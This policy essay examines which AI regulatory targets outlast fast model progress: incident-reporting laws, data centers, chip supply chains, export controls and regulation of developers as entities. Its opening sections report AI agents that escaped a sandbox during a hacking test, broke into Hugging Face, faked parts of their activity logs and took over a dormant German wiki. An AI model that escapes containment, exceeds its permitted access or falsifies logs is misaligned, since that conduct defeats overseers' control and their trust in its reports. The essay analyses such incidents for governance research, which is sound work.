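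Incident reporting in these states does not depend on release, but the rules probably did not require a report here either. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less certain that the exclusion applies, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They consider the requirement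 of greater catastrophic risk the hardest to meet.

They also wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that METR later found agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. The law's design is still awkward, because officials need an investigation to establish deception, but they are supposed to learn from the report that there is something to investigate.

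Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required a report of the incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably did not, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models already on it. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. They argue that a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use comes under the Act, and that the model inside that system then counts as being on the market. That argument fits everyday internal work better than a test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

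The Commission has taken a position between these readings. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. In October 2026 the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, a request that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first test of enforcement. The Commission had not found a breach by then, and no court has ruled on its interpretation. Even if the interpretation holds, officials can act only after a model has escaped. Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report on a model's abilities is due when the company puts the model on the market, so regulators may know little about an internal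 model until something goes wrong.

Reporting also depends on someone noticing the incident, as a separate case shows. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there. Outside researchers discovered the activity, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

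The pace of technology does not fully explain these gaps. GPT-4 had been available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023, so legislators could have known that companies keep powerful models in-house. Models later became able to do more damage there. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He has an interest in defending his own bill, but the governor vetoed it, so politics did at least help determine how far the state's rules reached.

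### The targets that lasted

The kinds of harm that rules need to address changed least. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, lists catastrophic risks that include AI evading human control and AI carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents did something recognizable as both, though on a much smaller scale than the law addresses. The legislators had identified the right dangers but set the threshold for reporting them too high.

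Large developers also remained a workable target. SB 53 places its heavier duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties apply to OpenAI whether a model's ability comes from pre-training or inference, and whether or not the company releases it. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that many more companies might reach the frontier if pre-training stopped producing gains. He said the opposite could also happen, because scaling inference favors companies that already own a lot of computing power. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved familiar companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed breakouts that summer, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

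Caputo pointed out that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to a "model", while the danger may come from a system or agent built around it. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, so evaluating each one separately could have underestimated what they could do together. If a rule applies to the developer, no one has to decide where one system ends and another begins.

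Total compute remained a usable target for rules, but a weaker one. Reasoning models and agents still run on large numbers of chips, and Ord reports that commercial frontier systems usually consume more compute in use than in training. Heavy use can also leave traces. According to Küsters, the first signs that OpenAI's staff could act on came from unusual load on their infrastructure, not from reading the models' reasoning. But inference is easier than training to spread across many locations, and an inspector cannot tell a dangerous experiment from ordinary customer traffic by counting chips. The inspector would need access to the company's records as well as its buildings.

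Legislators can address harm that occurs before a model's release by making developers' duties start earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law would still cover the same developers and harms. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objects that if the requirements eventually applied to smaller competitors, the cost could protect OpenAI from them. A revenue threshold would reduce that problem but leave smaller developers' experiments unmonitored.

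Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can misuse it, and a rule for large companies no longer covers most of the people who could. Governments can regulate the decision to publish, but an international rule would then need the agreement of every state where a company a few months behind the frontier might publish its own model.

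## Chip factories, data centers and power supply

A chip factory is much harder to copy than a model's weights, which can be copied in hours. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and a handful of companies control the hardest steps in making them. Some of those steps take longer than a model generation lasts. An international rule on factories, chips or data centers could therefore stay relevant while the models change. How long it stayed relevant would depend on which of these it covered and how they were measured.

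### How long each step takes

Chip production depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Leading-edge factories use these machines to make processors. In a step called advanced packaging, manufacturers then join each processor to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies it with data quickly.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists three steps at which one company has at least 80% of the world market: extreme ultraviolet lithography (ASML), leading-edge chip production (TSMC) and AI chip design (Nvidia). The three largest suppliers of high-bandwidth memory together have over 60% of that market.

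Nvidia's share of AI chips depends on what analysts count. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, attributes just over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips to Nvidia and most of the rest to Google and Amazon. Market-share figures may leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centers.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long a company must wait for each kind of expansion:

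| Project | Estimated time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months | Meta's expansion by 10,000 chips took 6 months |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years | typical projects |
| Building a data center of over 1,000 megawatts (MW) | 1–3 years | company plans |
| Building a very large power plant | 2–3 years | large US plants have taken 2–6 years |
| Re-equipping an existing chip factory | about 2 years | 12–18 months for delivery of new machines, mostly from ASML, then installation |
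| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | about 3 years of construction for TSMC's Arizona plant, plus permits and preparation |

Developers would release at least four generations of models in the time it takes to build a new chip factory. Planning and building a TSMC factory takes about as long as negotiating a standard like the one on AI risk management. A data center takes only one or two model generations to build.

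Electricity supply grows slowly for a different reason. Data centers need turbines to generate power and transformers to change its voltage, and the companies that make this equipment are reluctant to build more factories. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains that these factories take decades to pay for themselves, so at usual profit margins a new one is worth building only if demand from AI lasts 10 to 30 years.

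Grid connections are also scarce. In January 2026 Jeremie Eliahou of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that AI companies had requested about a terawatt of connections to the US grid, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). That is about 32 times New York State's peak demand, which Epoch AI puts at 31 gigawatts, so companies will probably never build most of what they requested. Eliahou considered on-site gas turbines the only near-term solution. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the developers of the largest projects proposed in 2025 intend to avoid the grid altogether by building and running their own power supply.

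### Data centers that went up faster

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, assembled its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. It put more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in an existing building and used them to train Grok 3. Four months is well within a single model generation, and Epoch gives up to two years as the usual time for a project of that size. Meta has tried something similar with temporary data centers in tents, which it aims to build in six months.

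Even sites that start from bare land have opened quickly. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, was corn and soybean fields in early 2024, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. By late 2025, its first seven buildings were drawing about 525 MW for Amazon's partner Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the site at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, the largest that Epoch tracks.

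Forecasts have also changed. In 2025 Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1,500 MW in late 2029 or 2030, four or five years after Meta began planning it. The November 2026 ranking lists Hyperion as reaching 1,632 MW in 2028.

The largest sites have therefore grown very quickly. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 with 30 MW of power, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, needed about 300 MW. By September 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, had about 946 MW, and New Carlisle overtook it within two months. Epoch counts only the power for computing hardware, while the 300 MW may include cooling, so the real growth could be somewhat larger.

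Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would soon slow. It estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's computing would add about a year to its lead times, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Growth at the largest individual sites has not slowed so far. Epoch reported in June 2026 that their record computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in Pilz and colleagues' data for 2019 to 2025. This doesn't refute Epoch's prediction, which concerned a company's whole stock of computing, but it does show that data centers have so far grown at nearly the pace of the models despite slow factories upstream.

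### Buildings last longer than thresholds

A data center can stay in place for years while its computing power multiplies, because companies add chips and replace old ones with better ones. Any figure about the site therefore soon goes out of date, though some do so faster than others. Pilz and colleagues measured how quickly the ten leading AI supercomputers grew between 2019 and 2025. The last column of this table extends their yearly rates over the four years it might take to write an international standard.

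| Measure of a leading site | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 1.6-fold | 7-fold |
| Cost of hardware | 1.9-fold | 13-fold |
| Power needed | 2.0-fold | 16-fold |
| Computing performance | 2.5-fold | 39-fold |

Recent growth has been faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and record computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At these rates, record power would rise 28-fold in four years and record computing capacity would rise 116-fold.

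A treaty that set its threshold in megawatts would go out of date more slowly than one that set it in operations per second, but it would still need regular updates. The drawback is that a fixed power threshold would allow more computing each year, though this amount would grow more slowly than computing at the frontier. Computing per watt at the leading sites improved 1.34-fold a year, so after four years a data center just below the threshold could do about 3.2 times as much computing as before.

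Epoch measures data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance. In September 2024, a threshold fixed at 100,000 H100-equivalents would have covered only the largest known site, Colossus. By the end of May 2026, more than twenty sites in Epoch's data had passed it.

A list of named facilities would have lasted better. Five sites held the record at some point between August 2024 and May 2026, and Epoch still listed all five as operating at the end of that period. New Carlisle took the lead three times as Amazon expanded it. Governments would have had to add new sites, but every site already listed would still have been an important data center.

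The entries could still mislead if they recorded only a site's owner. xAI built Colossus for its own models, but Epoch now lists Anthropic as its user. Anthropic also uses New Carlisle, which Amazon owns. When a site's user changes, a different company's models may create the risk, even though the building is the same. A useful declaration would therefore have to name a site's main users, and the owner would have to report when they changed.

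### What states would have to declare and inspect

The simplest rule would require each state to declare its large AI data centers. Negotiators would first need to define a single site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share an owner or operator. A treaty could use a similar definition and require states to declare each site's location, power supply, owner, main users, and number and type of chips. Annual declarations would be too infrequent. The New Carlisle site's capacity more than doubled in nine months, from about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to about 690,000 in March 2026.

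Other states could check many declarations from outside. Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, permits and satellite images. It dates the start of construction from a permit or the first clearing of land. It estimates a data center's power from the cooling equipment on the roofs and grounds or, when it knows the number and type of chips, from the electricity those chips need. Epoch AI says low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, although clouds can obscure a site and detailed images are less regular.

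This approach gives governments some warning, because when a company builds on an empty field, outsiders can usually see the work a year or more before the chips arrive. A conversion like Colossus gives much less notice because the building is already there. On-site gas turbines would remove the need for a grid connection, so inspectors would lose one record they could use. But the turbines may require air-quality permits, which Epoch already uses as evidence.

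Outside estimates of a data center's power use are too rough to settle disputes near a threshold. Epoch says about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW could therefore draw 75 or 135 MW, and its owner could plausibly deny that it exceeded a nearby threshold. Inspectors would have to visit such sites or examine their electricity records. Companies owned about 80% of AI supercomputing performance in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, according to Pilz and colleagues. Most visits would therefore be to private property, and governments would need laws giving foreign inspectors a right of entry.

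A chip register would be more demanding. Manufacturers would report each AI chip they sold, and buyers would report where they installed it and any later move or resale. Inspectors could then count the chips at a site and compare the total with the register, much as nuclear inspectors compare material with a state's accounts. The number of manufacturers is manageable. Epoch's sales data cover only the five largest makers of AI chips, and Epoch doubts that including smaller ones such as Cerebras and Intel would meaningfully change its estimates of total AI power use. There are far more buyers, and any of them could fail to report a resale.

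Rules for chip factories would last longest. States could declare each leading-edge factory and the lithography machines it received, and both lists would change slowly. Governments could use these declarations to estimate how much computing power to expect in the next few years, which would help them check a chip register. The declarations could not replace the register, because a factory's output does not show who will use the chips or for what purpose.

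### Smaller and scattered sites

A 100 MW threshold would be easy to avoid by splitting up sites. Eleven sites of 95 MW would together have slightly more power than New Carlisle, and none would have to be declared. Companies may spread out for commercial reasons anyway. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading site would need 9,000 MW by 2030 if past trends continued, more than any existing industrial facility uses. They expect that companies may divide training runs among several locations to get around the shortage of power.

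Much of the world's AI computing is already at sites that outsiders cannot identify. In September 2026 Epoch's dataset covered 86 sites that held an estimated 44% of it. The dataset that Pilz and colleagues published in 2025 covered much less, 10–20% of AI supercomputing capacity, although the two projects define what they count differently. Epoch says data centers below 100 MW are harder to find and can add up to a significant amount of power. A state that wanted to hide some of its computing could start with these smaller data centers.

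Ord points out that the shift toward inference, which is easy to spread across many sites, could also reduce governments' leverage. A company with many modest sites may not depend on officials to approve a power plant, as it would if it needed a huge amount of power in one place. But this shift may be less advanced than he expected. Eliahou said in January 2026 that training still used most of AI's power and was growing about as fast as inference.

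Negotiators could remove the incentive to split up sites by applying the threshold to each company's total computing. They would then need company accounts as well as satellite images, since images can't show that buildings in different states are being used for the same training run. A chip register would help because it would count chips wherever their owners put them.

### A second supply chain

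The concentration of the chip supply chain in ASML, TSMC and Nvidia is useful to rule-makers only as long as frontier developers depend on those companies. China is building an alternative. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. In *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site had about 112,000 of these chips, which together had the computing power of 81,000 H100s and used 170 MW.

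Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but around 18% of its power, if Epoch measured both sites the same way. The choice of unit could affect which countries a treaty covers. A 100 MW threshold would include Horinger, but one of 100,000 H100-equivalents would not. American negotiators might prefer the first and Chinese negotiators the second, even though both units are supposed to identify the same kind of site.

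The gap between the two supply chains is still wide, and Epoch projects Horinger will expand to only 141,000 H100-equivalents. But a rule that worked solely through Western and Taiwanese suppliers would already miss Horinger. A rule that applied to data centers would cover it whoever made the chips, provided China agreed to take part. A chip register would need Huawei's production figures as well as Nvidia's, and outsiders would find it hard to check them. Epoch, for example, cut its estimate of the number of Horinger's main chips from 118,000 to 104,700 in a single revision.

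### Chips that companies already own

A rule that applied only to new factories, data centers or chips would exempt everything already in place when it took effect. How much that matters depends on whether one measures the exempt computing as a share of the total or as an absolute amount.

The world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued and nobody retired any chips, today's stock would be about 30% of the total after one year, 9% after two and under 1% after four. A register that started today with only new chips would therefore cover nearly all AI computing within four years.

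The old chips could still train a frontier model. Colossus now has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter as many as Colossus 2. One developer using all of them at 40% of their top speed could perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold for a frontier model, in about ten days. Long lead times for new factories would not delay such a run. As algorithms became more efficient, the same chips could also produce more capable models every year until they wore out.

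Negotiators could require owners to register their existing chips within a fixed period. This would be easiest at large sites that outsiders already know about and hardest at small data centers, where there may be no reliable record of what the buyer originally received.

### Consent from two governments

The UN's scientific panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Pilz and colleagues had already found the same American and Chinese shares in their data on about 500 systems, so the panel's figures may not be independent confirmation. Both counts cover known clusters, and Pilz and colleagues warn that national shares could change dramatically as the industry grows. A cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since many companies rent computing from abroad.

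These shares make the negotiations simpler in one way, because an agreement between two governments would cover about 90% of the known computing. The physical requirements favor the same two countries. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of AI demand would take up about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of the UK's. Other countries can still host individual large sites. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, plans one for OpenAI that would reach about 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028, considerably more than any site had in 2026.

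The same concentration gives the United States and China each a veto over inspections. Inspections that excluded the United States would miss most of the world's largest clusters, and American officials would have little reason to accept inspections if China did not.

The existing agreements have other purposes. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic coercion (VOA, 2026). The signatories included Japan, South Korea and the UK, but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC is based. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings in this field. American and Chinese officials had also discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet in operation and was a much smaller commitment than admitting inspectors.

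## Export controls on computers and AI chips

The United States has limited foreign sales of powerful computers for decades, usually using a performance figure to define which computers count as powerful. Under export controls, a company needs a government license to sell certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs the US controls. It takes many of its limits from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that revise shared lists of sensitive goods every year.

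### Supercomputer limits from 1992 to 2006

From August 1991 to April 2006, exporters rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure they calculated from a machine's design. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the rating above which a sale to countries such as China and Russia needed a license. These are the main steps:

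| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, about doubling every year. Most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so if the 1996 limits had not been raised, selling an ordinary office computer to a Chinese military institute would have required a license.

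The government usually raised the threshold because processors had become faster, but the 2002 increase came before computers of the newly permitted power were widely available. The government justified it by predicting that they would be early that year. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that only one of the ten companies the government had listed was making such a machine by May. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. They also acted without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, which State Department officials said might make later agreements harder to reach.

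Raising the limit did not address clusters. A buyer could link many small computers, none of which needed a license, and use them as one large machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes clusters of ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single computer was 28,000. The rule's target still existed, but it had become a less reliable guide to the risk. How much this mattered was disputed. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that they did not match a single high-performance computer.

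Technology eventually made the unit itself obsolete. The MTOPS formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at. It therefore overstated the scientific power of ordinary systems by as much as a factor of two, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP):

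APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is each processor's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, on numbers at least 64 bits long. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives the example of a server with four processors, each with a top speed of 0.0052 teraflops. With a weighting factor of 0.3, its score is 4 × 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00624 weighted teraflops (WT). The formula does not add up computers linked by an ordinary network, so a thousand of these servers get the same score as one, and officials had in effect given up on controlling ordinary clusters.

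The United States adopted the new formula within four months, but that was a decade after a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark. GAO recommended an expert review in December 2000, and the panel that followed developed the replacement.

The new limit also had to be raised. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) records one increase, and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records another. In 2023 the limit rose from 29 to 70 WT because ordinary servers were approaching the old figure. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the members expected this to leave enough room for a few years' growth. The United States took 15 months to apply the members' decision.

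Between 2006 and 2023 the limit rose 93-fold, or about 31% a year. A large group of states can evidently keep using a performance limit for a long time if they meet regularly and are willing to change it.

### AI chips designed to stay under the limit

The 2006 formula was of little use for AI chips. It gives a score of zero to any processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers, and most of an AI chip's calculations use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The officials who replaced MTOPS had deliberately stopped counting calculations on such short numbers.

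In October 2022 BIS changed its policy and introduced a separate limit for AI chips going to China, because the government had begun to see AI as a military concern. A chip needed a license if it had both a processing speed of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits) and connections to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Connection speed matters because developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips.

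Nvidia had a way around the limits within about a month. Its A800 chip kept the processing speed of the restricted A100 but cut the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. This put it under one of the two limits, so it needed no license.

That redesign led the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to rewrite the limit in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), just over a year after the original rule. BIS dropped connection speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP), its name for the 4,800 measure, and on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. The density test lowered the limit to 1,600 TPP for the most densely packed chips, to prevent sellers from offering several small chips in place of one powerful one.

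Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) also describes a "gray zone" of weaker chips that sellers had to report before exporting, which gave officials some discretion where the numerical limits might fail. Nvidia still produced another chip for China, the H20, which scored less than half the 4,800 limit but had fast memory that suited it to running trained models. In 2025 the government first required licenses for the H20 and then agreed to grant them.

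Faster chips caused neither problem. An export limit sets a maximum, so a faster chip just exceeds it by more. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips add up to 12 million TPP. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, more than three times the limit. In the long run, progress would make the limit too strict, as it did when desktop computers caught up with the early MTOPS limits.

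Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell H200 chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. One condition was that a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to customers in the United States. The H200 was as powerful as before, but the government had changed its policy and decided to accept more of the same risk in return for sales.

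### Lithography machines

American export rules define lithography machines partly by physical properties, such as the wavelength of their light and the smallest feature they can print. The newest kind uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, while the best machines before it used light of 193 nanometers. A limit set anywhere between those two wavelengths covers every extreme ultraviolet machine, however fast later versions become.

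The rest of the definition has needed updates. While MTOPS was still in use, BIS changed the feature size in one lithography entry from 0.5 to 0.35 micrometers, which released older machines from the main controls. This change was small compared with the increases for computers. The 2012 Wassenaar changes revised the list's entry for chip-making equipment again.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added equipment for making certain chips below 16 nanometers to its export controls, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) changed the equipment rules again. Policy was the main cause of the 2023 expansion, but manufacturing technique also contributed, because chipmakers can expose the same wafer several times to print finer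 features than an older machine's rating suggests.

The category has therefore lasted much better than the exact definitions. Lithography equipment has been on the list since the 1990s, and countries still need it to make advanced chips. New kinds of light source arrive decades apart. Nvidia produced a compliant version of a chip in a month, but a manufacturer would struggle to do the same with a machine as complicated as this. The long lead times for chip factories also give governments more time to notice a purchase. But the United States depends on the Netherlands and Japan, where the leading manufacturers are, to apply similar limits.

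A definition that lasts a long time is not necessarily useful. The 2023 Wassenaar update removed technical data on four manufacturing processes from the American list. That entry had not changed since 1996, and by the time it was removed, manufacturers were using the processes to make golf clubs and cars.

### Where the customer has its headquarters

Export rules based on shipments don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. It reversed that position in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Rented computing was already familiar when the AI chip rules began, so the delay came more from policy and doubts about legal authority than from a new technology.

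The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country on a restricted list. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that operators must add up computing across linked data centers, and that chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of restricted companies.

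The rule now targets the customer, and the performance figure of 12 million TPP only triggers it. That figure is low enough for 750 H100s to reach. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold. As chips improve, customers will reach 12 million TPP with fewer of them, so the rule will cover steadily smaller users unless BIS raises the figure.

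A headquarters test should go out of date slowly, because large companies rarely move their headquarters and the test does not depend on which chip they use. BIS has applied one to chip exports worldwide since October 2023, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the new rule as extending the test to data-center access. Enforcement is harder because data centers must find out who ultimately owns their customers. Suppliers must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient.

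A related rule was soon suspended for political reasons. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company at least 50% owned by them (Cross, 2025, *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule*). Six weeks later the government suspended the rule as part of a trade deal with China, although nothing about corporate ownership had changed. The suspension was set to last until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

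### Two named models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company responded by blocking everyone on 12 June (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says that Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials that users could get past the models' safeguards. In late June, the government let about 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

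The restriction lasted 18 days, less than half the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. It ended because the government and the company reached an agreement, before newer models could make it irrelevant. The episode shows that a government can act quickly against a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but the same order would have achieved little against an open-weight model.

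### What a treaty could use

The history of the MTOPS limit supports the pacing objection, because advances in computing repeatedly made the limit obsolete and eventually made the unit obsolete too. The AI chip rules support it much less. BIS issued at least five major rules on advanced chips between October 2022 and November 2026, roughly one for each model generation, but the clearest technical failure came when a company designed a product around a published threshold. A treaty that used such a threshold would need a body that could add a redesigned chip to the controls within weeks, and the Wassenaar members meet only once a year.

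States could avoid using figures. According to VOA, the declaration that the United States and nine partners signed in November 2026 defines sensitive technology in words, including the goods, software and knowledge involved. Such broad wording will not go out of date, but each government can decide what the wording covers.

Production tools are a better target for a treaty, provided the few countries that produce them join. A list of named models would suit an emergency order but not a treaty, because negotiators would have to add each new model. Rules based on a company's location are durable, but the American version singles out China, whose consent a global agreement would need. A neutral version would place the same duties on every large AI company, wherever it had its headquarters or rented its chips.

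## The companies that build frontier models

A rule that places the same duties on every large AI company must define "large." In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest using a company's spending. They argue that laws on frontier AI should cover the businesses that develop the most powerful systems, not particular models or uses. They expect such laws to need fewer updates because the companies will change "far less quickly" than the models. They made this forecast without supporting data, but some is now available from the record since 2023.

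### The case for regulating developers

Part of their argument is that triggers based on models go out of date. Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. That same month, California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Training o1-mini almost certainly took less compute than that, but it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

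Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Pre-training used to take about 99% of it, but by 2025 industry observers thought later stages took 10 to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute wasted on runs that fail and restart. If a model kept learning after release, all of its use might count as training. Legislators could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently. The same model would then be above the threshold in only one of them.

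A legislature could ignore compute and regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

Other risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from thieves, or run hundreds of small models that are more dangerous together than one large model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a year after the paper came out worked together in a similar way.

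American law already treats banks and drugs differently for similar reasons. Regulators approve drugs one by one, because development takes years and a company can rarely make a pill riskier after shipping it. They supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. The comparison is convincing for closed models, which developers run and alter all the time. An open-weight model is more like a drug, because its developer loses control of it on publication.

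Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Without the part about plans, a new company could train a frontier model before the law applied to it. Covered companies might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of their systems, so nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a law could count spending on compute alone.

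### Who signed in 2023 and who signed in 2026

Governments have repeatedly asked leading AI companies to sign safety commitments, and the signatures roughly record which companies mattered. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names seven. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the 16 that signed at a summit in Seoul. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) keeps an updated list of the EU code's signatories. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

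| Company | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | EU code, list of September 2026 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
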